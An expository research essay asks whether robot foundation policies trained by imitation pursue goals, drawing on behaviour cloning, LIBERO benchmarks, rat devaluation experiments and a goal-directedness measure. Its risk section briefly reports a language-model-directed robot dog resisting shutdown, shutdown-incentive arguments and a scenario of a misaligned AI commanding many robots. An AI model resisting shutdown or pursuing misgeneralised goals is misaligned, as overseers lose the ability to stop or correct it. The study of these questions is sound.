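# Whether imitation-trained robot foundation policies are goal-directed

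## How robot foundation policies learn from demonstrations

A robot foundation policy is a single neural network, trained on recordings of many tasks and often many robots, that turns camera images and a written instruction into a robot's movements. Most current ones are vision-language-action models (VLAs), which developers build by taking a network already trained on images and text and training it to output robot actions. Google introduced the term in July 2023 with RT-2. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, RT-2's training data came from three test kitchens, where workers spent 17 months steering 13 robots by remote control through more than 130,000 performances of everyday tasks. People disagree about whether a policy trained this way only reproduces patterns of movement or, after copying enough purposeful behaviour, comes to pursue the results that the workers were after.

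A common failure shows how hard it is to decide between them by watching. A robot arm told to put a block in a bin reaches down, closes its gripper on air, rises, moves to the bin and opens the gripper over it. *FoRe* (Peng, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes this pattern in VLAs that pick up and place objects, and illustrates one case in which the arm continues the transport movement while the object stays on the table. A person trying to move the object would notice the empty hand and reach again. The robot's failure to do so suggests that it wasn't trying to move the object, but doesn't settle the question.

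Peng and colleagues offer two possible explanations for why a policy continues a task after a failed grasp. In successful demonstrations, the arm's pose matches the stage of the task, so a policy can come to treat a raised arm as the sign that transport has begun, even if the gripper is empty. Demonstrations also rarely include a second attempt, so the policy may lack a useful response even when the cameras show the failure. *FLARE* (Zhao, Tang and colleagues, 2026) attributes the problem to how people demonstrate. They approach a cup from the same side each time, and the datasets contain few failures, so the arm's position almost always predicts the state of the objects in the data.

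Four hypotheses could describe what a trained policy does. Under *trajectory replay*, it selects a stored movement and runs it regardless of what is now in the scene. Under *stimulus-response control*, it responds to each new observation with the action that went with similar observations in training. Under *target tracking*, it locates the relevant object and moves toward it, but does not choose actions by their results. Under *outcome pursuit*, it selects actions because they lead to a result, and changes them when they no longer do. The empty-handed trip to the bin fits trajectory replay and stimulus-response control, and it fits target tracking if the bin had become the target by then. The trip is evidence against outcome pursuit, but it is not decisive, because a policy that pursued the result but misread the image would make the same trip.

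### From a recording to a policy

The basic training method is behaviour cloning, in which the policy learns to predict the action a demonstrator took in each recorded situation. *A Factory-Floor Deployment Case Study of VLA Pipelines for Industrial Packaging Task* (Zhu, Schmitt et al., 2026) documents an example from a Siemens factory in Erlangen, Germany, where the researchers wanted a two-armed robot to take a transparent bag of accessories from a pile and tuck it into a cardboard package.

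The team began with teleoperated demonstrations, in which an operator moved the robot's grippers through the motion tracking of a Meta Quest 3 headset while cameras on the wrists and above the work area recorded the scene. Each attempt at the task made one episode, and the team gathered 2,535 of them on site, about ten hours of data. People reviewed every episode and threw out the faulty ones, less than 5% of the data. The team used the rest to fine-tune π0.5, a ready-made VLA from the company Physical Intelligence. Fine-tuning splits each episode into many pairs, each matching what the robot sensed at one moment with what the operator made it do next. The training algorithm adjusts the network's internal weights so that, given the sensor data, the network is more likely to output the operator's movement. After training, the team ran the policy on the robot, catalogued its failures and recorded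 more demonstrations to address them. The last round of training made about four passes through the whole dataset.

Ai, Amin and colleagues, in *π0.7*, write the objective for a later Physical Intelligence model in one line:

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{D}\left[\log \pi_\theta\left(a_{t:t+H} \mid o_{t-T:t},\, C_t\right)\right]$$

- $\theta$ stands for the network's weights, the only thing that training changes.
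- $D$ is the dataset of recorded episodes, and $\mathbb{E}_D$ is an average over moments drawn from it.
- $a_{t:t+H}$ is the action chunk, the short run of $H$ actions that the robot carried out in the recording from time $t$ onwards.
- $o_{t-T:t}$ is what the robot sensed over the recent past, up to time $t$: the images from its cameras and the positions of its joints.
- $C_t$ is the prompt, at its simplest an instruction such as "clean up the kitchen".
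- $\pi_\theta(\ldots)$ is the probability that the policy gives to the recorded chunk, given those observations and that prompt.

The logarithm makes the penalty steep when the policy gave almost no probability to the demonstrator's action. No term in the formula represents whether the bag is in the package. *LIBERO* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) defines each task by a yes-or-no test of the scene, but trains policies on a cloning loss as a substitute because learning from such a sparse signal is difficult.

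A policy can get better at predicting demonstrated actions and still fail at the task. *What Training Robot Policies Taught Me About Emergent Capabilities and Control*, an engineering student's account of entering a household-robot competition, describes a robot that jittered in place even as its prediction error fell. The network had learned a shortcut, a cue that predicts the right action in training but is not what makes the action right. It read the joint positions and continued whatever motion was already under way, so it never learned to start one. The team hid the joint positions during part of the training, at first 60% of the time, which forced the network to rely on the images. This is only one team's account, and its final competition score was 1.78%, but the cause resembles the one Peng and colleagues suspect for the empty-handed transport, where the policy relies on the arm's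 own pose instead of what the camera shows.

### The parts of a VLA

*An Anatomy of Vision-Language-Action Models* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) divides these systems into perception, a "brain" that combines the inputs, and an action module. π0.7 follows that outline. Its largest part is a vision-language model with four billion parameters, which its developers took from Google's Gemma 3 family and which had already learned about objects and words. A smaller network of 860 million parameters, called the action expert, takes the larger model's internal signals as input and produces the movement.

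The action expert generates movements by flow matching. In training, it is given demonstrated movements blended with random noise and learns in which direction to adjust the blend to recover the movement. In use, it starts from pure noise and adjusts it step by step, in five steps for π0.7, into a movement that suits the current images and instruction. Because the starting noise differs each time, the network can represent several distinct ways of doing a task. A network that output a single best guess might average them into a movement that appears in none of the demonstrations.

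RT-2 produced one action at a time, about five per second in its smallest version, and its robots moved jerkily. π0.7 produces a chunk of 50 actions at once. The robot executes 15 or 25 of them, then switches to a new chunk computed from newer images. Most of the company's robots run at 50 actions per second, so a full chunk covers one second and the robot switches chunks two or three times per second. Xu and colleagues describe chunking as a compromise in which the policy computes chunks one after another but computes all the actions within a chunk in parallel.

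This arrangement is closed-loop control, which rules out the simplest form of trajectory replay, where a robot runs one long recording from start to finish without using its cameras. The movement could still unfold much as a recording would, because the network may give little weight to the new images that arrive several times a second and rely mostly on the joint positions.

Executing actions in chunks can also make a policy steadier, so a robot that moves with apparent resolve for two seconds may do so because of the execution scheme rather than the network. The competition entrant compared two ways of running the same kind of policy. When the policy made a new prediction at every time step and averaged the overlapping predictions, it succeeded on roughly 30% of navigation tasks. When it executed all 50 actions before taking in a new image, it succeeded on 100%. The entrant attributed the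 difference to the network having no record of its recent actions, so that halfway through a doorway it might act as if the door were still shut.

Memory is a weak point of many VLAs. Zhao and colleagues model the standard VLA as a policy whose next action chunk depends only on the current image and the instruction. After a missed grasp, the input to such a policy shows a raised arm, a closed gripper and whatever the camera can see between the fingers, but no record of the attempt. When Zhu and colleagues were preparing the packaging task at a mock work cell in a Siemens research lab, they had to drop a useful step, shaking the bag to settle its contents, partly because a policy without memory struggles with repetitive motion. π0.7, by contrast, takes in up to six past frames from each camera, spaced one second apart.

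### Where practice departs from pure cloning

"Imitation-trained" now covers a range of training methods. In April 2026 the company Generalist announced GEN-1, whose base model was trained without robot data, on more than half a million hours of recordings from devices worn by people going about their activities. Generalist then used about one hour of robot data per task to adapt the model to the task and the robot's body at the same time. The π0.7 dataset mixes demonstrations with video filmed from a person's point of view, material from the web, failed episodes labelled as such, and runs by an earlier model improved through reward-based fine-tuning.

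Even when training is close to pure cloning, the demonstrations may include recoveries from failure. In 242 of the 2,535 Erlangen episodes, the operator steered the robot into a failed state, such as a missed grasp or a grip on two bags at once, and then showed how to recover. A policy trained on this data may simply be copying when it reaches again after a miss. The retry would be better evidence of outcome pursuit if the training data contained no recoveries, so a report of a retry means little without that information. Even with the recovery demonstrations, the Erlangen policy's success rate fell short of the team's expectations, and poor or failed grasps occurred in 15% of the failed episodes.

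### The LIBERO benchmark

Much of the evidence about VLAs comes from simulation, where researchers can repeat a scene exactly and change one thing in it. The usual testbed is LIBERO, which Liu and colleagues built to study whether a robot that learns tasks one after another keeps the earlier ones. It has 130 tasks, each with a written instruction and 50 demonstrations that human experts recorded by steering the simulated arm with a SpaceMouse, a desktop controller. Three suites of ten tasks each isolate one kind of variation:

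- In LIBERO-Spatial the robot must put a bowl on a plate, and two identical bowls differ only in where they stand.
- In LIBERO-Object each task involves a different object to pick up and place.
- In LIBERO-Goal the objects and their positions stay the same, and only the task changes.

The remaining 100 tasks mix these demands, and ten of them, known as LIBERO-Long, require longer sequences of steps. A short logical formula, such as On(A, B) for "A is on B", defines success, and the simulation stops once the formula is true.

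Robotics groups now use LIBERO mainly as a general benchmark. They train on its demonstrations and report the share of successful runs. Peng and colleagues, for instance, ran 50 episodes on each of 40 tasks. In their comparison, OpenVLA, an early open-source VLA, succeeded in 76.5% of runs, π0.5 in 92.1%, and OpenVLA-OFT, a refined version of OpenVLA, in 97.1%.

These scores are weak evidence about whether a policy is goal-directed. *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) points out that the standard protocol tests a policy on the tasks it trained on, with barely perceptible changes to the scene, and concludes that scores above 90% largely reflect rote memorisation. The standard scores alone cannot establish this, since a policy that pursued outcomes would also pass, but they cannot rule it out either. In LIBERO-Goal, a policy that had stored ten movements and used the instruction only to pick one could do very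 well, because the success formula checks where the objects are and not how they got there. A score of 97% is compatible with all four hypotheses, and distinguishing them requires testing policies in scenes that differ from the demonstrations.

### Why the difference matters for risk

Some accounts of danger from robots assume that the robots pursue outcomes. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016) models a robot that can disable its own off switch before a person presses it. A robot with a task has a reason to do so even if nobody gave it a drive for self-preservation, since, as the paper quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". According to the paper, a robot that treats the press as information about what the person wants has an incentive to leave the switch alone, provided the person is reasonably rational. *Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, a RAND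 paper by Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025), considers an attacker or a misaligned AI that sends harmful instructions to a great many robots, which carry them out "with intelligent autonomy". The robots' goal comes from outside in this case, but the threat is far greater if they can get around locked doors and people who try to stop them.

Whether having a goal leads a system to resist shutdown is disputed. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) describes the usual argument that staying on helps with a wide range of goals, so systems with such goals will probably try to stay on and avoid being shut down. Thorstad replies that a system may have several goals, including respect for human preferences, and that what serves one goal need not serve the whole set. Thorstad is disputing the claim that it is difficult to design competent systems that would accept shutdown when their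 actions would lead to an existential catastrophe. Expecting a robot to push past someone's arm on its way to the bin requires much weaker assumptions, but one of them is still that the robot adapts its actions to achieve a result. In Palisade Research's *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!*, a robot dog acted to prevent its shutdown in 3 of 10 physical trials, but it was directed by a language model, not a policy cloned from demonstrations.

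A robot that acts from habit will not resist being shut down, but it may cause accidents, for example by continuing to pour hot water after the cup has been moved. In *The case for physical AI safety*, Häon and Stocking (2026) distinguish accidental harm from the pursuit of harmful goals, and note that for decades the main danger from robots has been failed collision detection. Fences and force limits reduce that danger, but they help less with a robot that hands a knife to a toddler. Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson, founders of a research group on the safety of physical AI, give this example and object that existing safety standards cover only immediate harm on impact. They add that physical actions are often irreversible, and that shutting down robots already in use may require physical work in many warehouses, hospitals and homes, which takes time even when no robot resists.

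## What would count as pursuing a goal

A robot that acts from habit can make the same movements as one that is pursuing a goal, as long as nothing unusual happens. Psychologists and biologists have argued for more than a century about how to tell habit from goal pursuit in animals.

### The same end by different means

In *The Principles of Psychology* (1918; preface dated 1890), James compares iron filings with Romeo. Filings fly to a nearby magnet and stick to it, but if a card covers the poles, they press against the card and never move around its edge. Romeo also heads straight for Juliet, but if a wall separates them, he climbs it or finds another way to her. Romeo can keep changing his path to reach a fixed end, whereas the filings' path is fixed and whether they arrive depends on what is in the way. James took the pursuit of future ends, together with a choice of means, as the mark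 of a mind at work.

James also reports an experiment that casts some doubt on the criterion. A headless frog will wipe acid off its right knee with its right foot, and if that foot has been amputated, it will often use the left one. The physiologists Pflüger and Lewes reasoned that if the acid merely triggered the right leg, the stump would wave and the left leg would stay still. They concluded that the purpose of the movement was to remove the acid. James declined to judge whether they were right, and elsewhere in the book he compares such frogs' movements to those of a jumping-jack toy. Either a spinal cord can pursue ends, or a change of means is weaker evidence of goal pursuit than the Romeo example suggests.

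Twentieth-century philosophers looked for a criterion for goal-directedness that did not mention minds. Lee and McShea (2020), in *Operationalizing Goal Directedness*, trace two properties to the work of Sommerhoff and Ernest Nagel. Persistence is the tendency to return to a path toward the goal after a disturbance, and plasticity is the tendency to find such a path from many starting points. A homing torpedo shows persistence when the noise of passing whales draws it off course and it turns back toward its target ship once they have gone. It shows plasticity because it finds the ship whether it is launched from the south or the west.

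A marble in a bowl also has both properties, since it rolls to the bottom from wherever it starts. Nagel excluded the marble because it has no internal parts that adjust to one another, as the torpedo's microphones and rudder do. Others proposed different exclusions, and no definition won general acceptance. McShea eventually stopped looking for one and described a structure that most goal-directed systems share, in which a surrounding field steers the thing inside it. For example, a sugar gradient steers a bacterium that swims up it.

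The torpedo is the more difficult case for robots. It steers toward a sound without ever choosing between means, and a policy that steers its gripper toward a cup wherever the cup has gone would be persistent and plastic in the same way. Target tracking would therefore count as goal pursuit under Sommerhoff's and Nagel's properties, but James's criterion would also require the policy to find a way around an obstacle.

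### Whether the goal has to be inside

Behaviour often doesn't show what goal a system has, or whether it has one. *Goal Attributions in Biology* (Okasha, 2022) gives the example of a salmon swimming toward a home stream that has dried up. The stream cannot be steering the fish, because it no longer exists. People also drop goals halfway and take up others, so the behavioural criterion of persistence can hardly be the reason for counting human action as goal-directed.

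Okasha concludes that if goal-directed processes have anything in common, it is probably an inner state that represents the goal and helps to cause the behaviour. In the simplest case, a system compares this inner state with its actual state and acts to change its actual state. The representation does not have to be conscious. The philosopher Woodfield made a similar proposal in 1976. He took wanting as the core case and allowed a broader sense that covers any inner state sufficiently like wanting. Nagel objected that a tadpole grows into a frog without containing anything much like a desire, and Okasha agrees that the analogy with wanting fails in that case. The objection matters less for robots, because their behaviour at least resembles the core case.

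According to Okasha, Daniel Dennett holds that there is no sharp line between having a goal and behaving as if one had it. The only question is whether it helps to take the *intentional stance*, which means explaining and predicting a system's behaviour by treating it as having beliefs and desires. On this view, a VLA that reliably behaves as if it wants the bag in the package has that goal, whatever the network computes. Okasha accepts that if a system behaved exactly as it would with real intentions, no behavioural experiment could show that it lacked them.

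In practice the evidence is seldom that complete, and attributing a goal can predict behaviour well until someone changes the right detail. *Portia* spiders appear to scan the terrain before making long detours to reach their prey, even when they lose sight of it on the way. According to Okasha, experiments showed that the spiders follow a rule of thumb instead of a plan: they turn one way or the other depending on whether they see horizontal lines. In an arena where the lines led nowhere, the rule and a plan would presumably produce different behaviour, and the intentional stance would stop giving good predictions. The dispute between Dennett and those who require an inner representation therefore matters less as the range of tests grows.

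To say that a policy pursues an outcome is to make a claim about what causes its actions. Direct evidence would be a representation of the outcome inside the network that is shown to control the robot's movement. The policy's behavior can also be evidence, if its actions change when their outcomes change and the rest of the scene stays much the same. Animal psychologists have built their experiments around such changes.

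### Habits and goal-directed actions in rats

When a rat presses a lever and gets food, it may press because it wants the food and knows that pressing brings it, or because the sight of the lever has come to trigger the movement. Heyes and Dickinson, whose work *GOALIATH* summarises, count the pressing as goal-directed if it meets two criteria. The animal must show that it knows the relation between the action and its outcome (the belief criterion) and that it in some sense wants the outcome (the desire criterion). *The why, what, where, when and how of goal-directed choice* sets similar requirements and adds that the animal must use an internal representation of the desired outcome to select its actions.

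The test for wanting is *outcome devaluation*, in which the experimenter makes the result worthless and watches whether the action declines. In *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, Adams and Dickinson (1981) trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food and gave them another kind whether or not they pressed. The experimenters then gave some rats an aversion to the earned food and the control group an aversion to the free food. They used lithium chloride injections to make the animals ill after eating (Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson, 2005, *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*).

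Finally, the rats could press the lever again, but pressing now produced nothing. If it had delivered the nauseating food, the rats could have learned on the spot to press less, as they would after any punishment. Without food, any difference between the groups had to come from what the rats already knew. The rats with an aversion to the food they had worked for pressed less than the control group. General queasiness cannot explain the difference, because both groups had been ill. Adams and Dickinson confirmed afterwards that the two aversions were about equally strong, and they got the same result in a second experiment that alternated the two foods within each session. The rats seem to have combined two separate lessons, that pressing brings this food and that this food is now bad.

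Under other training conditions, rats keep pressing a lever for food they would refuse if offered it. Bouton (2021), in *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior*, reports that such a habit can form after about 360 rewarded presses when the rat has the lever for long sessions. In an experiment where pressing produced food only during a 30-second tone, and only during about half of the tones, the rats were still goal-directed after roughly 1,054 rewarded presses. When food was available during every tone, a habit formed. Bouton proposes that rats attend less to what they are doing once the reward is fully predictable. Dickinson likewise concluded that the same activity can be an action or a habit, depending on the training. Behaviour cloning involves no reward that could become predictable, so Bouton's explanation does not carry over to VLAs, even though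 nearly all their demonstrations succeed.

The test for knowledge changes what the action does. In the version *The three principles of action* describes, pressing the lever now prevents the food from coming. A goal-directed rat stops pressing, while a rat acting from habit continues. Psychologists call the general procedure *contingency degradation*, because it weakens or breaks the link between action and result. In another version, the food comes to depend on a different action, and the animal has to learn which. Okasha considers this too strict a requirement. An animal might act from something like a belief and a desire and still be unable to work out a new causal relation, so failing the test doesn't prove that it acts from habit.

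### The same tests for a robot

Neither procedure transfers directly to a VLA. It has no appetite to reduce, and its weights normally stay fixed while it works, so it cannot gradually learn that a lever has stopped working. An experimenter can still vary the scene, the instruction and, if the policy has a memory, the events of the last few seconds.

The nearest equivalent of devaluation is to give the robot a task that is already complete, such as "put the bowl on the plate" when the bowl is on the plate. A policy that acts for the result should stay still, whereas one that repeats a routine will pick the bowl up and put it down again, or reach for the spot where the bowl usually stands. But staying still is ambiguous because demonstrations often end with a finished scene and a motionless arm, so a policy that has only linked images to actions might also stay still. The experimenter can make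 this explanation less likely by starting the arm in the pose where demonstrations begin, or by putting the bowl on the plate by hand while the arm is moving toward it.

The test also needs a control scene, the counterpart to Adams and Dickinson's control group, since a policy may freeze simply because a scene is unfamiliar. The control scene could have a mug on the plate and the bowl on the table, which would be about as unusual as the finished scene but leave the task undone. If a policy stayed still in the finished scene but moved the bowl in the control scene, it would be responding to more than novelty.

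Balleine and colleagues found another way a devaluation test can mislead. They trained 16 thirsty rats to pull a chain and then press a lever, or to do the same actions in the opposite order, with half the rats learning each sequence. After a single session in which the sequence earned sugar solution, half the rats were immediately injected with lithium chloride to put them off the sugar. The others were injected six hours later, too late to have that effect. In a test without sugar the next day, the rats injected immediately performed the second action less than the others did, but performed the first just as much.

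The first action looked like a habit. But in a second experiment, all the rats became ill straight after the session, and the half that tasted the sugar again before the test did cut back on the first action. *Motivational control of goal directed action* states the general principle that an animal has to encounter an outcome in a given state to learn what it is worth in that state. The rats were insensitive earlier because they had not found out that the sugar was now unpleasant.

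A robot that picks up a bowl already on its plate may have the goal of putting it there and fail to detect that the task is done. Before calling the behaviour habitual, an experimenter would have to show that the policy can distinguish a finished scene from an unfinished one.

As an example of contingency degradation, suppose a robot has learned to press a button that opens a drawer and then take out a spoon, and the experimenter disconnects the button. A policy without memory receives nearly the same image after each useless press, so it may keep pressing indefinitely even if it is pressing to open the drawer. π0.7 also takes in past frames, so it could in principle register that it had pressed the button and the drawer had stayed shut. A fairer test for other policies would make the fault visible, for instance by leaving the button's cable unplugged on the table, and would add a handle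 so the robot could open the drawer another way. In the control scene, the unplugged cable would belong to an irrelevant object. The robot would still need to know what an unplugged cable means, and a system trained mostly to move objects around might well not know this.

No published study seems to have run either test with these kinds of controls on a VLA. The standard version of LIBERO cannot be used for the finished-task test because it ends each episode as soon as the task succeeds.

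### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turn Dennett's idea into a number. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), is the extent to which one can predict a policy's decisions better by assuming that it pursues a particular goal than by guessing at random:

$$\mathrm{MEG}_{U}(\pi)=\max_{\pi'\in\Pi_U}\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{D}\left(\log \pi'(D\mid \mathrm{Pa}_D)-\log\frac{1}{|\mathrm{dom}(D)|}\right)\right]$$

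- $U$ is the utility function, which states the goal by giving each result a score, such as +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it.
- $\pi$ is the policy under test, and $\mathbb{E}_\pi$ is an average over the situations it meets and the actions it takes in them.
- $D$ is a decision, $\mathrm{Pa}_D$ is what the policy has to go on when it decides, and $|\mathrm{dom}(D)|$ is the number of available actions.
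- $\Pi_U$ is a set of imaginary policies. For each level of success at $U$ that is possible, it contains the most random policy that reaches that level.
- $\pi'$ is the member of that set that best predicts what the real policy does.

Including every level of success allows a clumsy policy to count as pursuing the goal. Choosing the most random policy at each level avoids assuming anything about the behaviour beyond how well it serves the goal.

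The paper's example is a mouse in the middle of a corridor, with cheese to the left or the right with equal probability. If the mouse always goes to the cheese, the best model predicts every move with probability 1, whose natural logarithm is 0. Random guessing gives each move a probability of one half, whose natural logarithm is −0.69. The mouse's score is the difference, 0 − (−0.69) = 0.69 nats, or ln 2. A mouse that goes to the cheese 80% of the time scores −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19 nats, and one that chooses at random scores 0.

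Now replace the mouse with a robot arm that can reach left or right for a block. One policy looks for the block and reaches toward it. The other is a pure replay and always reaches left. Their scores depend on where the experimenter puts the block:

| Position of the block | Policy that looks for the block | Policy that always reaches left |
|---|---|---|
| Always on the left | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| On the left in 90% of trials | 0.69 | 0.37 |
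| On the left in 50% of trials | 0.69 | 0 |

In the top row both arms always get the block, so assuming that they want it predicts both perfectly. In the middle row the replaying arm gets the block nine times out of ten, and the best model is a policy that reaches toward the block with probability 0.9. Its average log-probability is 0.9 ln 0.9 + 0.1 ln 0.1, or about −0.325, and adding 0.693 gives 0.37. The replaying arm's score falls to zero only when the block is equally likely to be on either side.

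A benchmark that hardly moves its objects keeps a policy close to the top row. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that MEG describes behaviour only in the situations in which it is measured. They suggest that a true goal might be one that still predicts behaviour when the situations change, but leave this to future work.

Moving the block can identify replay, but it can't distinguish between the other hypotheses. An arm that reaches for the block without regard to what happens next also scores 0.69. An arm that always reached away from the block would get the same score, because consistent avoidance is as predictable as consistent approach and the measure doesn't depend on the sign.

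The choice of goal also affects the score. If the utility function can refer to the policy's own actions, any policy that always does the same thing in the same situation gets the maximum score, because its goal can be described as acting the way it did. A robot's utility function should therefore score where the block ends up, not how the arm moved. If the robot's actions cannot affect the result, the score is zero whatever it does. With the drawer button disconnected and no handle, MEG would give the same score to a robot that kept pressing the button and one that gave up. The test is informative because the handle gives the robot a second way to open the drawer.

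MacDermott and colleagues tried the measure on small simulated problems, including a 4-by-10 grid with a cliff along one edge. The score fell as they made the policy more random and as they enlarged the area that counted as the goal, since success at an easier task is weaker evidence of aiming at it. The calculation requires running other policies in the same environment, and they warn that it may be intractable for larger problems. A VLA controlling several joints at 50 decisions a second faces a far larger problem than any they tested.

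### What the four hypotheses predict

The four hypotheses differ in what would make the policy change its behavior. Under trajectory replay, no change after the start affects what the policy does, as with the shotgun in Pflüger and Lewes's argument. Under stimulus-response control, the policy changes its behavior only when the cue changes, like a rat acting out of habit. Under target tracking, it does so only when the object moves, as a torpedo changes course when its target ship moves. Under outcome pursuit, it does so when its action stops working, even if the target is still in plain view.

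| What changes | Trajectory replay | Stimulus-response control | Target tracking | Outcome pursuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The target moves | Reaches for the old place | Reaches correctly if the demonstrations covered similar positions, and otherwise for a familiar place | Follows the target | Follows the target if the task still needs it |
| The target is removed | Makes the whole movement anyway | Responds to whatever else in the image is familiar, possibly with the whole movement | Stops, drifts or goes to a similar object | Searches, finds a substitute or stops |
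| A grasp fails | Carries on to the bin | Carries on or reaches again, depending on what followed similar images in training | Reaches again as long as the object is still the target | Reaches again, and tries another grip if it keeps missing |
| The usual route is blocked | Runs into the obstacle | Collides or freezes, unless the demonstrations included similar obstacles | Pushes toward the target | Goes round, moves the obstacle or uses other means |
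| The goal is already met | Performs the task again | Moves or stays still, depending on whether the arm's pose or the finished scene has more influence | Goes to the target and handles it again | Leaves the scene alone |

The conditions in the stimulus-response column are the main obstacle to a clean test. As with the Erlangen robot's retries, a policy that only linked observations to actions could match every row of the outcome-pursuit column if its training data contained moved targets, detours and finished tasks as well as retries. Outsiders often cannot check this for large VLAs because the developers do not publish all of the data.

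If a robot reaches a target that has been moved, that is good evidence that it isn't just replaying movements from its training, but little evidence of anything more. Blocking the route or presenting a finished task better distinguishes tracking a target from pursuing an outcome, because in both tests the target is visible and going straight to it is wrong. A detour still isn't conclusive, as the spiders show, and if the robot's control software includes collision avoidance, that software may have produced the detour without the policy. The case for outcome pursuit would be stronger if the same policy also stopped once the task was complete and tried another method when one failed, since a single rule of thumb is unlikely to produce all of these behaviors.

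Failures are hard to interpret because a policy could be pursuing the result and still hit a barrier, having misjudged the distance or never learned to move its elbow out of the way. Different hypotheses can also be true of different parts of a task. For example, the policy might track the object while reaching for it, then replay a stored movement on the way to the bin.

### Goals that come from an instruction

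A VLA usually receives its goal in words from a person. Where a goal comes from seems a poor test of whose goal it is, so the goal need not belong only to the person who gave the instruction. The crew chooses a torpedo's target, but Lee and McShea still treat the torpedo as a standard case of goal-directedness. People also pursue goals they take on from employers and teachers.

MEG can show what the instruction contributes. Suppose a robot puts a block in the left or right bin as instructed, and hears each instruction half of the time. If the utility function depends only on the block's final position, the score is 0, because the robot uses both bins equally often. If the function instead rewards whichever bin was requested, the score rises to 0.69. MacDermott and colleagues point out more generally that the goal-directedness of an agent that follows instructions appears fully only when the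 instruction is among the variables that define the goal. On this account, the policy's goal is to bring about whatever the instruction describes.

Such a goal may last only as long as the instruction does. A policy that worked toward a clean kitchen only while prompted to would have no lasting interest in clean kitchens. Even a temporary goal could give a robot a reason to resist being switched off, because the robot in Russell's example needs to want the coffee only until it has fetched it. How long the goal lasts matters more for concerns about robots that keep their own plans from one task to the next.

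An instruction also does not guarantee that the policy pursues what the instruction names. Okasha discusses plankton that move up and down during the day in response to light, though the behaviour probably evolved for a benefit that varies with light, such as avoiding predators. Similarly, the result that controls a policy could differ from the one its developers intended. A policy might work toward having its gripper open above the bin, which in the demonstrations nearly always meant that the block was inside. If it did so competently in new situations, this would be *goal misgeneralisation*, the competent pursuit of an unintended goal. A test for only the intended goal might classify the policy as having no goal.

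### A matter of degree

Lee and McShea argue that goal-directedness comes in degrees and has at least two components, persistence and plasticity. They measure persistence by how much more often than chance a thing moves toward the goal after a disturbance. They measure plasticity by how much longer its paths are than a direct path to the goal, and how this difference depends on the starting distance. They applied both measures to bacteria swimming up a chemical gradient and to a person following a heat gradient, and found that the two measures seem to be partly independent. They set no threshold above which a system counts as goal-directed. A robot arm could score well on persistence and badly on plasticity if it reliably returned to a cup after being pushed aside but found the cup only from the side that the demonstrators used.

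Okasha thinks the line between real and apparent goals may well be blurred, but points out that there are still clear cases on either side. Romeo differs from the iron filings even if a headless frog is hard to classify. How goal-directed behavior is can also vary within a single animal. Bouton describes habits that became goal-directed again when the rats moved to a different setting or received an unexpected reward. In the chain experiment, one action depended on the value of the sugar, while the other, seconds earlier, did not. A VLA that gets around an obstacle on the way to a cup may still carry an empty gripper to the bin, so a result from one step of a task is weak evidence about the next.

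## The argument from the training objective

The case against goal pursuit in cloned policies can start from the training formula alone:

1. Behaviour cloning scores a policy by the probability it gives to the demonstrator's recorded actions.
2. The score has no term for what those actions bring about.
3. Training favours only what improves the score.
4. Therefore nothing in training favours pursuing results.

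The description of the score is accurate for pure behaviour cloning but less accurate for π0.7, whose training data included runs by a reward-trained model.

Results still affect which recordings enter the dataset. Operators usually carry on until the task is done, and the Erlangen team threw out its faulty episodes, so the policy learns to predict actions that mostly worked. The sceptic can accept this without weakening their argument much, since a policy can copy movements that worked without representing what they achieved.

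The sceptic's conclusion also requires assuming that keeping track of results never helps to predict what a demonstrator does next. Training favours any internal computation that improves the predictions. The formula has no term for cups, for example, yet a network may have to find the cup in the image to predict where the operator will reach.

That assumption is doubtful, because demonstrators act for the sake of results. An operator reaches again for a cup that slips from the gripper, and doesn't pull a drawer that is already open. Someone who knew what the operator wanted could predict both without having seen either happen before. The main reply to the sceptic is that a policy trained on varied enough situations may predict best by inferring the demonstrator's goal. However, a policy could predict just as well in every situation the recordings cover by using a long enough list of associations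 between images and movements.

### Ten places for a cup

A small example shows how much depends on the data. Suppose a cup can stand in any of ten places on a table, and the demonstrator always reaches to where it is. The policy chooses once where to reach, and its loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the demonstrator's choice. A policy that tracks the cup gives the correct place a probability of 1, so its loss is zero.

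A policy that ignores the cup can do no better than learn how often each place occurs. If all ten are equally common, it gives each a probability of 0.1 and loses −ln 0.1 = ln 10, or about 2.30 nats per decision. If the cup is in one place in 95% of demonstrations and the rest are spread evenly over the other nine, the average loss is much smaller:

$$-0.95\ln 0.95-0.05\ln\frac{0.05}{9}\approx 0.049+0.260\approx 0.31$$

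| Where the cup stands in the demonstrations | Loss if the policy tracks the cup | Loss if it ignores the cup |
|---|---|---|
| Equally often in all ten places | 0 | 2.30 |
| In one place 95% of the time | 0 | 0.31 |
| Always in the same place | 0 | 0 |

The gap between the two losses measures how strongly training favours tracking. It is about seven times larger when the cup's positions vary evenly than in the 95% arrangement, and it disappears if the cup never moves. Even 0.31 may overstate the incentive, because LIBERO supplies only 50 demonstrations per task. At that size, 5% would be two or three recordings, which a large network could memorise individually instead of learning to look for the cup.

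Including already finished tasks in the training data might favour outcome pursuit over target tracking, though varying the cup's position does not. Suppose that in one decision out of a hundred, the cup is already where it belongs and the demonstrator stays still. A policy that can't distinguish these cases from the rest incurs about 0.056 nats of extra loss per decision, roughly a fortieth of the loss from ignoring a cup whose position varies freely. But the policy could remove this loss by learning a visual cue for staying still, without pursuing the outcome.

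Real robot datasets are less varied than their size suggests. In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) examined Open X-Embodiment, a pool of more than a million episodes from many separately collected datasets. They found little variety within each dataset and little overlap between them, so the background or camera angle can reveal which dataset an image resembles and therefore which tasks are likely. In simulation, they told three policies trained on this pool to put a spoon on a towel. All three went to pick up a Coke can instead, a task from a different part of the pool.

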